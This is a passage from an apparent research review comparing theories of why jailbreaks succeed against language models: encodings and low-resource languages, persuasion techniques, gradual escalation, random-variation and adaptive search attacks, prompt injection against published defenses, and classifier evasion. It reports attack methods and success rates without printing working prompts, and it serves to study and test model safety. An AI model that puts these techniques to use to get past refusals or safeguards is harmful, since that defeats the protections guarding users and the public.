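Leetspeak shows another limit of the theory. GPT-4 and Claude both understood it almost every time, but the attack rarely succeeded. Safety training may generalize to text that closely resembles ordinary English, but the theory doesn't specify how far. Burying the request among unrelated ones, without encoding it, succeeded 44 percent of the time on GPT-4 and 47 percent on Claude, more often than Base64 did.

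### Did better readers bring new weaknesses?

Wei and colleagues expected the problem to grow as models got larger, because each new ability would give attackers another kind of input to try. For example, they wrote that GPT-5 might be able to follow instructions in ROT13, which GPT-4 couldn't do reliably.

The prediction that models would learn to read harder ciphers was right. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that the reasoning model o4-mini was much better than GPT-4o at Atbash, a letter-substitution cipher that is rarer in pretraining text than the similar Caesar cipher. Most models still scored near zero on complex ciphers, even with examples in the prompt.

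*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang et al., 2026) applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them ciphers, to harmless science questions and measured how much accuracy Anthropic's models lost. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost 33.1 percent of its normal accuracy on average, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7 percent. Opus 4.5 could decode several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 couldn't. Because the questions were harmless, these results are evidence about U but not about R.

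The evidence on refusals is more mixed. In *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning*, Rivasseau (2026) tested unfamiliar ciphers with the models' reasoning switched off. Older models produced gibberish, some newer ones gave harmful answers, and GPT-5.5 mostly refused. The first two results fit the forecast, but GPT-5.5 shows that a model can learn to read a cipher without becoming easy to attack with it.

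A model that reasons before answering may not need safety training in each encoding, because it can decode a request into English, which its safety training does cover. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) includes an example in which the model o1 receives a harmful request in ROT13. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the request, identifies it as an attempt to get around the rules, and refuses. OpenAI chose this example to illustrate its method, so the example doesn't show how often this happens.

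Base64 worked on 38 percent of requests to Claude v1.3, whereas each of Franco's fixed templates, which included several encodings, worked on at most about 1 percent of requests to Opus 4.8. Franco used different requests and a stricter standard for success, but those differences probably don't explain the whole drop. The drop fits the theory's prediction that encodings stop working once safety training covers them. But the role-play template failed too, so the drop isn't specific to encodings. Anthropic may have covered each kind of attack separately or made its models better at refusing.

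### Low-resource languages

Low-resource languages, which have little text online, offer a more natural test. Developers do much of their safety training in English, but pretraining teaches models at least some of many other languages. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful requests into low-resource languages. The attack succeeded 79 percent of the time on GPT-4, compared with less than 15 percent for high-resource languages, according to the review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026).

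Translation alone has since become much less effective on some commercial models. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested models from five companies, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiZulu and isiXhosa. When 47 requests were sent as single messages, the success rate exceeded 10 percent only on DeepSeek's model, where it reached 17 percent in isiZulu and 13 percent in Kiswahili. The requests came from the MultiJail collection, whose original paper reported an 83 percent success rate for Kiswahili on GPT-3.5 Turbo in 2023.

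Marx and Dunaiski also tried longer conversations. They translated 55 conversations that had worked as jailbreaks in English, then had people hold similar ones and adapt to the model's replies.

| Language | Automated conversations: harmful (%) | Human red-teamers: harmful (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 73 | 88 |
| Afrikaans | 69 | 89 |
| Kiswahili | 62 | 63 |
| isiZulu | 49 | 62 |
| isiXhosa | 46 | 58 |

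English had the highest success rates in the automated conversations, though it should have had the lowest if less safety training in a language made a model more vulnerable. The formula could explain this, because the models gave more irrelevant or garbled responses in isiZulu and isiXhosa, which suggests that U was lower in those languages. The English conversations also succeeded so often that a gap in safety training could have raised the rate only a little.

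Marx and Dunaiski argue that translation quality is the critical factor, partly because human red-teamers succeeded more often than automated translations did. But the success rate also rose by 15 percentage points in English, which needed no translation, so most of the gain could have come from people adapting their prompts to the model's replies. Marx and Dunaiski also found a strong correlation between translation quality and success (0.87 to 0.92, depending on the measure). This is better evidence, although the models are also weakest in the languages with poor translations.

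Other recent tests still find a safety gap between languages. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) compared 18 languages in four tiers, ordered by how much text is available. Safety dropped sharply between the second and third tiers on every model tested. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* describes a test in 12 Indian languages in which safety declined steadily as resources did. It adds that models follow instructions less reliably in such languages, so both U and R fall. The theory therefore predicts the most harm from languages that a model understands well but that safety training has neglected, and these may not be the rarest.

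Sarvam-30B, a model built for Indian languages, seems to recognize that a translated request is harmful but not to refuse it. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) found that the direction representing harm in the middle of the network was nearly the same for English and Indian languages, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means identical. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) also concludes that models represent the harm in low-resource languages but fail to act on it.

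Ifebi and colleagues place the problem slightly earlier, arguing that requests in low-resource languages produce activations that align poorly with the directions that lead to refusal, so a working refusal mechanism never starts. *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* found a common refusal direction across 14 languages, which supports the idea that the mechanism isn't specific to English. All this suggests a narrower version of the theory, in which safety training fails to connect harm to refusal for some kinds of input, even when the model can detect the harm.

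### Avoiding a refusal without getting a good answer

An attack that gets past safety training may also use inputs that the model handles badly. Murphy, Bowen and colleagues (2025) found signs of this in *Jailbreak-Tuning* when they compared types of attack. They fine-tuned models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on a small number of harmful examples that contained a jailbreak, then used the same jailbreak on the tuned models. They scored responses to 60 requests with Souly and colleagues' measure of answer quality.

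Attacks that the models refused less often generally scored higher. But many attacks based on mismatched generalization, which used ciphers and low-resource languages, scored much lower than their refusal rates would suggest, probably because the models wrote poor answers in ciphers and those languages. Attacks based on competing objectives, which left the answer in ordinary English, had the highest scores on nearly every model.

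The formula is therefore incomplete, because an attack needs the model to answer well in the same code or language, as well as to understand the request. Murphy and colleagues expected such attacks to become more dangerous as models improved. Zhu and colleagues measured smaller losses of accuracy in stronger models, which fits that expectation. But we can't combine the two results directly, since one study fine-tuned its models on harmful data and the other used harmless questions.

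Murphy and colleagues also compared translating the whole exchange with leaving the request in English and asking for the answer in another language. On average, English requests produced the more harmful model. This seems surprising, because safety training covers English requests better than any others. They suggest that safety training may include fewer English requests that call for a foreign answer than requests written entirely in another language. That is possible, but nobody outside the AI companies can check it, and the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain.

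### Combined attacks on gpt-oss-20b

Developers can't include every combination of attacks in safety training, so a combination might work even when each attack in it fails alone. Shida, Imai and Kansa tested this on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026). They combined a comparison of good and bad answers, an expert persona, and a demand that the model assess its own response. They wrote ten prompts for each of seven kinds of harm.

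| Parts of the attack | Successful categories, out of 7 | Reported success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison alone | 1 | 14.3 |
| Comparison and persona | 2 | 28.6 |
| Persona and self-assessment | 3 | 42.9 |
| Comparison and self-assessment | 5 | 71.4 |
| All three | 5 | 71.4 |

The success rates are the number of successful categories divided by seven, not the share of the 70 prompts that succeeded. The main finding is a rise from one category to five, which could be chance (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p = 0.10). Shida and colleagues don't report results for the persona or the self-assessment alone, so we can't conclude from the table that the model resisted each part on its own. Adding the persona to the other two parts made no difference.

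The paper presents the result as support for mismatched generalization but explains it differently, arguing that several tasks at once overload the model's reasoning about safety. If unfamiliarity is the cause, training on some combinations of tasks should help the model resist them even if they remain just as demanding, whereas overload should weaken the model even when the tasks are familiar. The comparison also presents harmful content as educational, so competing objectives could explain the result. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

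### Can anyone show that safety training missed something?

Developers of the leading models keep their safety data secret. Wei and colleagues acknowledged that they could therefore confirm their hypotheses only indirectly, and they called for open replications of safety-trained models. Without direct evidence of what safety training covered, the theory risks becoming circular. If we infer that safety training didn't cover an input because an attack with it succeeded, we can't then use the lack of coverage to explain the success.

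With open safety data, researchers could count how often each language or encoding appears and predict which ones will work before running any attacks. The usual substitute, a language's share of text on the web, is closer to a measure of how well pretraining covers the language, and so of U, than of how well safety training does. It is also a crude measure. Afrikaans and Kiswahili have the same share of the web collection that Marx and Dunaiski used, 0.0095 percent, but human red-teamers succeeded 89 percent of the time in one and 63 percent in the other.

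Another way to test this is to add the missing coverage and see whether the weakness disappears. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024) for an unusually simple attack that turned harmful requests into questions about the past. With 20 attempts per request, the attack succeeded on 74 percent of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, while the original requests never succeeded. They then fine-tuned the model on refusals of past-tense versions of 50 requests, mixed with ordinary conversations, and tested it on 50 other requests.

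| Share of refusals in the added training | Past-tense success (%) | Refusals of harmless borderline requests (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No added training | 74 | 3 |
| 2 percent | 24 | 6 |
| 5 percent | 0 | 22 |
| 10 percent | 2 | 32 |
| 30 percent | 0 | 61 |

The tuned model refused past-tense requests it hadn't seen, which is the best evidence here that coverage matters. But it also refused many more harmless requests, so part of the improvement may come from refusing more of everything. The 2 percent mixture is the most informative, since it cut the attack's success by two thirds with few additional wrong refusals. A useful control would be to train another copy of the model on the same number of refusals of present-tense requests. If the improvement comes from coverage, that copy should improve much less.

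The past-tense attack also shows how hard it is to guess what safety training has missed, because questions about the past are ordinary English. Requests in the future tense succeeded less often. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet they worked 5 percent of the time, compared with 53 percent for the past tense, and on GPT-3.5 Turbo they worked 25 percent of the time. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety data may contain more requests about future or hypothetical events. They also suggest that a model may treat questions about history as more innocent, in which case the attack would work because the user's intent seems harmless, not because safety training failed to cover the past tense.

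Researchers can test whether a model reads a cipher by giving it harmless text, so they can use the theory to predict, without circularity, that attacks in ciphers the model can't read will fail. The theory is much worse at predicting which readable forms will work. A capable model can read requests in leetspeak, Base64, verse or the past tense, but someone who knew only the theory could hardly have ranked them by how well they work as attacks.

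### Safeguards as capable as the model

Wei and colleagues argued that safeguards may have to be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a condition they called safety-capability parity. A filter that can't decode Base64 can't recognize a harmful request written in it. A model that decodes requests in its own reasoning, as o1 did with ROT13, comes close to parity because the attack and the defense rely on the same abilities.

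A safeguard can still fail on the same kinds of input as the model. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that input filters on OpenAI's o1 models blocked an average of 78 percent of harmful requests written in the present tense but only 27 percent of those in the past tense. Any filter that can parse one tense can parse the other, so better parsing wouldn't have closed this gap. The past-tense attack succeeded against the o1 models themselves on 78 to 84 percent of requests within 20 attempts, though their answers were often less useful than those of other models.

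Anthropic's classifiers, separate models that screen exchanges for harmful content, have done better against ciphers. Zhu and colleagues tried their jailbreaks on 25 harmful biology requests and found that the classifiers caught most of the jailbreaks almost every time. Some complex ciphers got past the classifiers in 52 to 92 percent of cases, but they also reduced the target model's accuracy by roughly a third. That loss will probably shrink as models get better at working in cipher, which would help attackers.

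The most successful attack in the same study added a string before the question, which a program had optimized to get past the classifiers. It got past them in 92 to 100 percent of cases and reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5 percent. The question was unchanged, so the classifiers' failure wasn't due to an inability to read it. Parity between the safeguard and the model helps against attacks that depend on such an inability, but this attack didn't depend on one.

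## The persuasion theory: the model can be talked round like a person

A persuasive request uses ordinary language, with nothing for a safeguard to decode, and adds a reason to agree, such as that an expert approves, time is short, or the model has just helped with something similar. Red-teamers who work this way expect such reasons to work on a model because they work on people. One of them told Inie and colleagues that he wrote directions for a human being.

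The theory doesn't require a model to have feelings. Models learned from human writing, in which people defer to experts, return favors and stick to what they have agreed to. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) argues that models pick up these patterns of influence from human dialogue. If a mention of an expert's approval usually comes before agreement in the training text, adding one to a prompt should make agreement more likely:

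P(agreement | request, persuasive cue) > P(agreement | request, neutral text)

Practitioners tend to conflate the claim that persuasive wording raises compliance with the claim that the psychology of human persuasion predicts which wording will do so. But persuasive wording could work for reasons unrelated to psychology, in which case a textbook on influence would be no better a guide than any other list of ways to reword a request.

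### Forty techniques

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin et al., 2024) lists 40 persuasion techniques from research in psychology, communication, sociology and marketing, grouped into 13 strategies. The techniques range from logical appeal and expert endorsement to threats and rumors. The grandmother prompt counts as an emotional appeal.

A language model rewrote 42 harmful requests, covering 14 kinds of harm, 20 times with each of 40 persuasion techniques, which made 33,600 prompts for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored the responses from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a success. GPT-3.5 refused the plain requests, but logical appeal and authority endorsement succeeded more than 60 percent of the time for some kinds of harm. Threats did poorly. Which techniques worked best also depended on the subject. Logical appeal worked better for unlicensed legal advice than for political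 campaigning, while appeals to negative emotion worked better for campaigning.

In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues tried all 40 techniques on each of 50 requests up to ten times, stopping at the first success, so a request could receive as many as 400 prompts. They succeeded on 92 percent of requests to Llama 2 7B and to GPT-4, and on 94 percent to GPT-3.5. If each prompt had an independent 0.6 percent chance of working, 400 prompts would succeed at least once on 91 percent of requests.

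The comparison with PAIR, an automated attack that revises its own prompts, is more informative because Zeng and colleagues roughly matched the number of prompts. After three rounds, the persuasive prompts had succeeded on 88 percent of requests to GPT-4, compared with 54 percent for PAIR. They led by similar margins on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. This is fair evidence that the techniques help people design attacks. But Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam (2025) later found, in *Uncovering the Persuasive Fingerprint of LLMs in Jailbreaking Attacks*, that PAIR beat their persuasive prompts on five of six open models.

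The persuasive prompts never worked on Claude 1 or Claude 2 in those three rounds. Claude had also learned from human writing, so the theory gave no reason to expect this resistance. Zeng and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's use of AI feedback in training may explain it. They also argue that stronger models may be easier to persuade, since GPT-4 was more vulnerable than GPT-3.5 in early rounds. But after three rounds, the success rates were 88 percent for GPT-4 and 86 percent for GPT-3.5, a difference of one request out of 50.

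### What else a persuasive rewrite changes

A persuasive rewrite is usually longer than the original request, uses different words and gives the user a different apparent purpose. It may also ask for less. In one example from Zeng and colleagues, an emotional appeal about explosives ends by asking for a high-level account of the chemistry. In another, the user claims to be a forensic scientist doing academic work. A model that helped people with legitimate purposes would respond to that claim even if it were not open to persuasion in any psychological sense.

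*Iterative Prompting with Persuasion Skills in Jailbreaking Large Language Models* (2025) lists logical appeal, authority endorsement, misrepresentation and evidence-based persuasion as the techniques that worked best for Zeng's team. All four can make a request look more legitimate, so the apparent-purpose explanation fits their success at least as well as the persuasion theory does.

The exact wording seems to matter too. Zeng and colleagues tested a defense that rephrases persuasive prompts before the target model receives them. In the example they print, the rephrased prompt kept its emotional appeal. Rephrasing still cut the attacks' success rate from 92 to 60 percent on GPT-4 and from 92 to 34 percent on Llama 2. If the appeal alone were responsible for the attacks' success, rephrasing should have lowered the rate less.

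Extra attempts can also look like an effect of persuasion. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam tried each plain request once, but tried seven persuasive versions of it, one for each of seven principles of persuasion. On Llama 3, success rose from 20 to 46 percent, but seven independent tries with the plain request could have raised it to as much as 79 percent (1 − 0.8⁷). By the same calculation, extra tries could explain the whole gain on Vicuna and DeepSeek-R1, but not on Llama 2, Gemma 3 or Phi-4, where plain requests succeeded about 2 percent of the time or less and persuasive ones about 30 percent.

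### Seven principles with matched controls

*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating persuasion. It tested the seven principles of influence developed by the psychologist Robert Cialdini, who was on the research team. The researchers asked GPT-4o mini either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a local anesthetic. For each principle, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control matched for length, tone and context. In the authority pair, for example, the request came with an endorsement from either a famous AI developer or a man who knew nothing about AI. They ran every combination 1,000 times, for a total of 28,000 conversations, and also used GPT-4o mini to judge whether each response complied. Average compliance rose from 33.3 percent with the controls to 72.0 percent with the persuasive prompts.

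The follow-up, *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026), tested three models that reason before answering: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. Across 126,000 conversations involving six regulated substances, compliance rose from 35.3 to 51.3 percent. It rose for all 21 combinations of model and principle, and 19 of the increases were statistically significant.

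| Principle | Insult, GPT-4o mini: control → persuasive (%) | Lidocaine, GPT-4o mini (%) | Six substances, three newer models (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority: an expert asks or approves | 32 → 72 | 5 → 95 | 25 → 35 |
| Commitment: the model has just granted a milder request | 19 → 100 | 1 → 100 | 47 → 83 |
| Liking: the user praises the model | 28 → 50 | 100 → 100 | 19 → 26 |
| Reciprocity: the user has done the model a favor | 12 → 23 | 85 → 92 | 24 → 31 |
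| Scarcity: time is running out | 13 → 85 | 48 → 77 | 54 → 63 |
| Social proof: others do the same | 90 → 96 | 1 → 18 | 57 → 76 |
| Unity: the user is family, or like family | 2 → 47 | 30 → 54 | 23 → 45 |

These experiments are the best evidence that persuasive wording raises compliance. Some of the pairs differ by only a few words. In the 2026 unity pair, either a stranger or a sister asks a chemistry student for help, and compliance is nearly twice as high when it's the sister. Length can't explain that, but a sister's question may also seem more innocent.

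On the lidocaine request, incidental wording changed compliance as much as any persuasion principle did. Compliance with the seven control prompts ranged from 0.7 percent for the bare question to 99.9 percent for a prompt that praised humans over other animals and introduced the request as a favor and a chemistry question.

In the 2026 study, the control for commitment was again the bare question, which succeeded 47 percent of the time. The persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity each beat their own controls, but all four succeeded less often than the bare question.

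Newer models also seem harder to persuade. In a pilot with GPT-4o, persuasion raised compliance from 23 to 33 percent. Those figures exclude 22 of 49 combinations, in which the model either always complied with the control or never complied even with persuasion. If the excluded combinations count as no effect, the average gain is about 6 percentage points. For the 2026 study, Meincke and colleagues chose substances that the models neither always refused nor always explained, so persuasion had room to make a difference. We can't tell from the results how much it would help with requests that models almost always refuse. Franco's single persuasive rewrites, for instance, rarely worked on Anthropic's larger 2026 models.

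In *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (Dolan, 2026), Meincke and Shapiro say that compliance drops sharply when newer models detect a persuasion tactic, so the researchers had to make their appeals less obvious. They compare this to people, who also resist tactics they recognize. The comparison may be apt, but it makes the theory harder to test, because if compliance and refusal can both count as human-like, its proponents have to specify in advance which appeals a model will detect.

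### Does human psychology predict which appeals work?

To test this properly, we would need a ranking of the same appeals by their effect on people, which none of these studies provides. Cialdini's principles have no fixed order of strength, and Zeng's taxonomy doesn't rank its techniques by their effect on people either. Research on scams regroups the principles instead of ranking them. A scheme in *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* puts commitment and reciprocity in the same group, but the Pennsylvania experiments found commitment the most effective and reciprocity among the least effective.

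If the models all absorbed the same human patterns, the principles should rank in the same order on each of them. Ranked by the increase over the control, the principles follow a broadly similar order in the two Pennsylvania studies (rank correlation about 0.7). But their order in the 2026 study is almost unrelated to the average order that Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam found on six open models (about 0.1). Authority came first on two of those models and last on another. Commitment was fifth or sixth on all six.

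The two teams meant different things by commitment. Meincke and colleagues had the model answer a milder question first. Alizadeh Noughabi and Zarrinkalam had another model rewrite the harmful request as a single prompt, so the target model had made no earlier commitment. An attacker who knew only that commitment influences people couldn't have predicted how much this difference would matter. Meincke and colleagues warn against treating their results as a general ranking, because the effects depend so much on phrasing.

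The size of the effects doesn't match the human pattern either. The researchers say the effects on GPT-4o mini were about ten times as large as those typical of social science experiments. Meincke and Shapiro also told Dolan that citing a survey of people makes a model more likely to comply, while citing a survey of AIs has no effect. This fits the idea that models reproduce patterns from human text better than it fits social proof as psychologists define it, in which people follow others like themselves. The survey finding doesn't seem to hold for every model, since the 2025 insult prompt cited other language models and still raised GPT-4o mini's compliance slightly, from 90 to 96 percent.

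### Small first steps

Many attackers escalate gradually, starting with harmless questions and asking for slightly more each time. They expect the model to keep going because it has already agreed to so much. The commitment results support a short version of this, but the persuasive prompt included an exchange that the control lacked, in which an assistant fully answered a similar question. Both the persona theory and the model's tendency to continue text would lead us to expect another full answer after that example, even if the model has no human-like wish to be consistent.

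Comparisons of longer conversations with single prompts give mixed results. *One-Shot is Enough* (2025) cites earlier results in which people who attacked over several turns got past one defense 70.4 percent of the time, while automated single-prompt attacks never did. That comparison also varies whether a person or a program made the attack. The paper then used simple rules to merge such conversations into single prompts, which worked as well as the original conversations and often better. A model that receives everything in one prompt hasn't agreed to any earlier request, so commitment can't explain those successes.

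*MultiBreak* (2026) found that conversations succeeded more often than single prompts with the same harmful goals, but a separate attack program wrote the single prompts and may have been weaker. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) trained the same attacking model with either one message or up to three. On the hardest tasks, success during training peaked at 73.1 percent with one message and 77.4 percent with up to three. Three messages leave little room for a gradual approach, but the small gap suggests that a good opening message can account for most of an attack's success.

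*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared five multi-turn attacks on 159 harmful requests to find out why some beat others. The ranking changed when the researchers held the number of turns, retries and strategies constant. The method an attack used to write its messages explained most of the remaining differences. Revising failed messages and deciding when to retry or back off helped moderately.

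*PsychJail* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest evidence about timing. Its attacking model could use Zeng's 40 techniques across up to five messages. The researchers tested it with 543 requests on four small open models.

| Target model | Success by first message (%) | By second (%) | By third (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2 | 78.3 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 70.5 | 90.4 | 92.6 |
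| Gemma 2 9B | 64.3 | 79.9 | 81.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 63.2 | 91.0 | 93.6 |

Most successes needed no escalation. But the training gave a success in the second message half the reward of one in the first, which favored opening with the strongest message. When Feng and colleagues removed this incentive, successes came later and the overall rate on Qwen fell slightly, from 93.0 to 90.4 percent. The results show that one message is often enough against these models, but they don't show that a patient approach would fail. The second message added 11 to 28 percentage points to the success rate. That gain could come from building on the first message or just from having another try, and sending the second message in a fresh conversation would help separate the two.

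An explicit list of persuasion techniques seems to have added little. TROJail, a rival attack that also trains over whole conversations but has no such list, averaged 86.2 percent, compared with 87.3 percent for PsychJail. Storytelling and logical appeal accounted for the most successes on every model. Commitment and relationship tactics accounted for 7.8 percent of successes on Mistral and at most 2.5 percent on the others. Because the attacking model chose its own tactics, these shares partly reflect how often it used each one. Feng and colleagues say that showing what each tactic causes would require assigning tactics at random, at matched points in a conversation.

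### A control that would isolate persuasion

Random assignment would still leave the problem that a persuasive rewrite changes the request. An experimenter could solve this by keeping the harmful request word for word and varying only the text around it. Some versions would include an appeal, some would state an innocent purpose, some would do both and some neither, with neutral sentences making up the length. The effect of persuasion would be

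(average ASR with the appeal) − (average ASR without it)

calculated separately for prompts with and without the innocent purpose. If the appeal helps only by making the user seem legitimate, it should add little once the prompt already states a good reason. Each principle would need many different wordings, because the Pennsylvania controls show how misleading a single one can be.

To test whether human psychology predicts the ranking, the experimenter would also have to try the same appeals on people, using a request they are reluctant to grant, and publish the resulting order before testing any model. Seven principles are too few for a sensitive test, since the rank correlation would have to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 percent level. With Zeng's 40 techniques, a correlation of about 0.31 would be enough.

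## The view that many attempts matter more than any theory

Some of the red-teamers whom Inie and colleagues interviewed compared their work to alchemy and declined to explain it. Their attitude suggests the view that the number of varied attempts predicts success better than any theory about the model. On this view, an attacker sends many different prompts, keeps the ones that work, and only then asks why they worked, so the explanation may have played no part in finding them.

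If many attempts matter more than any theory, success should rise steadily with the number of attempts, even when the attacker varies the prompts at random, and nothing should distinguish successful prompts from failed ones. An attacker with a theory should also need about as many attempts as one without. This last prediction matters most, because a theory that doesn't reduce the number of attempts is no use to an attacker, even if it explains the results well.

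### Random changes to the same request

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, tested an attack that uses almost no theory. A program repeatedly sent a harmful request, making new small random changes to its spelling and capitalization each time, until the model gave a harmful answer or the attempts ran out. With up to 10,000 attempts at each of 159 requests, the attack succeeded on 89 percent of requests to GPT-4o and 78 percent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The same requests succeeded 0.6 percent of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet when sent once and unchanged.

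The success rate rose so regularly that the researchers could fit a formula to it:

−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

Here *N* is the number of attempts, and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each model. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the attack succeeded on 41 percent of requests within 100 attempts and 78 percent within 10,000. Fitting the curve to those two points gives *a* ≈ 3.2 and *b* ≈ 0.28, so each tenfold increase in attempts cuts −log(ASR) roughly in half. The curve implies a success rate of about 62 percent after 1,000 attempts and 88 percent after 100,000. Hughes and colleagues tested such forecasts by fitting the formula to the first 1,000 attempts and predicting the rate after 10,000. For text, the predictions were off by an average of 4.4 percentage points.

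The researchers found no significant relationship between the random changes that worked and the content of the requests. When they had the target models describe lists of successful and failed prompts, the descriptions showed no difference either. The trial-and-error view predicts this, but the successes weren't pure luck. The successful prompts worked 46 percent of the time when sent to Claude 3.5 Sonnet again, compared with about 4 percent for a new variation on the curve above. Part of that gap exists because the successful prompts came from easier requests, but some variations were probably also better than others in a way that nobody could describe. Random changes also worked 3.5 to 22 times as often as resending the original request, so varying the input helped more than just drawing more responses.

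Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the exact shape of the curve. In Biroli's model, each request has its own barrier E, and after N attempts

ASR ≈ average over requests of [1 − exp(−N × e^(−E))]

Requests with low barriers succeed after fewer attempts than those with high barriers. If the barriers follow a bell curve, the share of requests that have not yet succeeded falls more and more steeply as attempts increase, rather than following a power law with a fixed exponent. This could explain why the forecasts by Hughes and colleagues were too low for the models with the highest final success rates.

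Biroli predicted the results of 10,000 attempts from 100 variations per request, on small models with downloadable weights. However, the main experiments collected 300 responses to each variation, so the forecast used 30,000 responses per request to predict 10,000. Most of the variations were random changes to the numbers a model uses to represent its input, which ordinary users can't alter.

Researchers can use either curve to estimate how many requests an attacker will get a model to comply with, but not to find the prompt that will work for a particular request. Past attempts on one model do give some indication of which requests will take more attempts on another. Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by the number of attempts each took, and the rankings for most pairs of models had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8.

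### Adaptive attacks on published defenses

Developers often test a defense against a fixed list of known attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) let the attacker adapt to the defense instead. Their automated attacks repeatedly propose prompts, score the results, and use the most promising ones to propose more. They attacked 12 published defenses, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero, and got past most of them more than 90 percent of the time.

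Many of the tests used prompt injection hidden in an email or document that the model reads while doing a task for a user. Two defenses that rely on careful wording of the developer's prompt had let through as few as 1 percent of the fixed attacks, but an automated search beat both more than 95 percent of the time. Against a model trained to resist such attacks, the success rate rose from 2 percent with fixed attacks to 96 percent with the search. One filter did somewhat better, with the search succeeding 71 percent of the time.

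These results are strong evidence that an attacker who keeps trying will beat a defense that looks sound when tested on a fixed list of attacks. They don't show that the attacker needs no ideas, because a language model suggested the changes in the search, and it presumably knew many published attacks from its training data. Nasr and colleagues noticed encodings, poems, other languages and fake system messages among its attempts, but no completely new strategy.

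Knowledge of the defense helped too. One defense runs the model a second time with a different task and compares its actions in the two runs. The search beat it 76 percent of the time without details of how it worked and 95 percent of the time when the researchers supplied them. More attempts didn't always help, since the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 allowed queries.

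### People and programs compared

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 participants. Both people and the automated search tried 29 combinations of task, model and defense. At least one person succeeded on every combination, while the search succeeded on 69 percent, but this compares hundreds of people with a single run of one program. Three participants tried all 29 combinations. The best of them succeeded on 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search.

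*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), a study by the security company Dreadnode, analyzes 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users at 30 challenges on the company's own practice platform. Many of the challenges involved getting a model to reveal a secret. Users who automated at least some of their attempts solved 69.5 percent of the challenges they tried, compared with 47.6 percent for those who worked by hand. The researchers say automation predicted success better than the attack technique did, which is close to the sceptic's position.

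The automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and the manual ones 8.0, so the comparison is largely between many attempts and few. The researchers also used the number of attempts to help decide which sessions were automated. Users chose their own methods, and those who could write a program may have been more skilled or more determined.

One automated session succeeded on its 614th attempt, with a prompt that included a misspelled name. It is hard to see what theory would have suggested the misspelling. In another challenge, a person got the secret on the 12th attempt by presenting it as the answer to a riddle. Successful manual attacks took a median of 1.5 minutes and automated ones 11.6 minutes, but Mulla and colleagues point out that few people would automate a challenge they could solve in a minute.

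Neither study compares the cost of a successful attack. The contest's seven main prizes totaled $14,600, with another $200 for the shortest successful prompt in each challenge. Hughes and colleagues spent $9 on up to 100 random variations per request to GPT-4o and succeeded on half of the requests. The tasks were too different to tell from these figures which approach is cheaper.

### The June 2026 test of Anthropic's models

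Franco's tests show how well searching works against leading commercial models. Franco heads the AI Security Lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence. The lab tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 in June 2026 and added Fable 5.1 later. It is not affiliated with Anthropic, but it used its own attack tool, HackAgent, and benefits if the tool finds failures. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* recommends testing every new version of a model this way.

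The strongest attack was a tree search. An attacking model wrote several prompts for a request, dropped the weak ones and developed the promising ones over up to three rounds. An automatic score picked out possible successes, which counted only if four of Franco's five judge models agreed. The judges came from different companies, but they saw only what the score had picked out, so they couldn't recover any successes it had missed.

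| Attack and responses counted | Opus 4.8 (%) | Fable 5 (%) | Fable 5.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all requests | 8.5 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| Tree search, only where the model replied | 10.1 | 9.7 | 12.1 |
| One persuasive rewrite, all requests | 3.0 | 0.4 | 7.6 |
| One persuasive rewrite, only where the model replied | 3.1 | 0.7 | 9.5 |

Adaptive search accounted for most of the successes. Tree search and a simpler method that kept revising one prompt together produced 76 percent of the confirmed successes on Opus 4.8 and 92 percent on Fable 5. On Fable 5.1, which was tested only with tree search and persuasion, tree search produced 53 percent.

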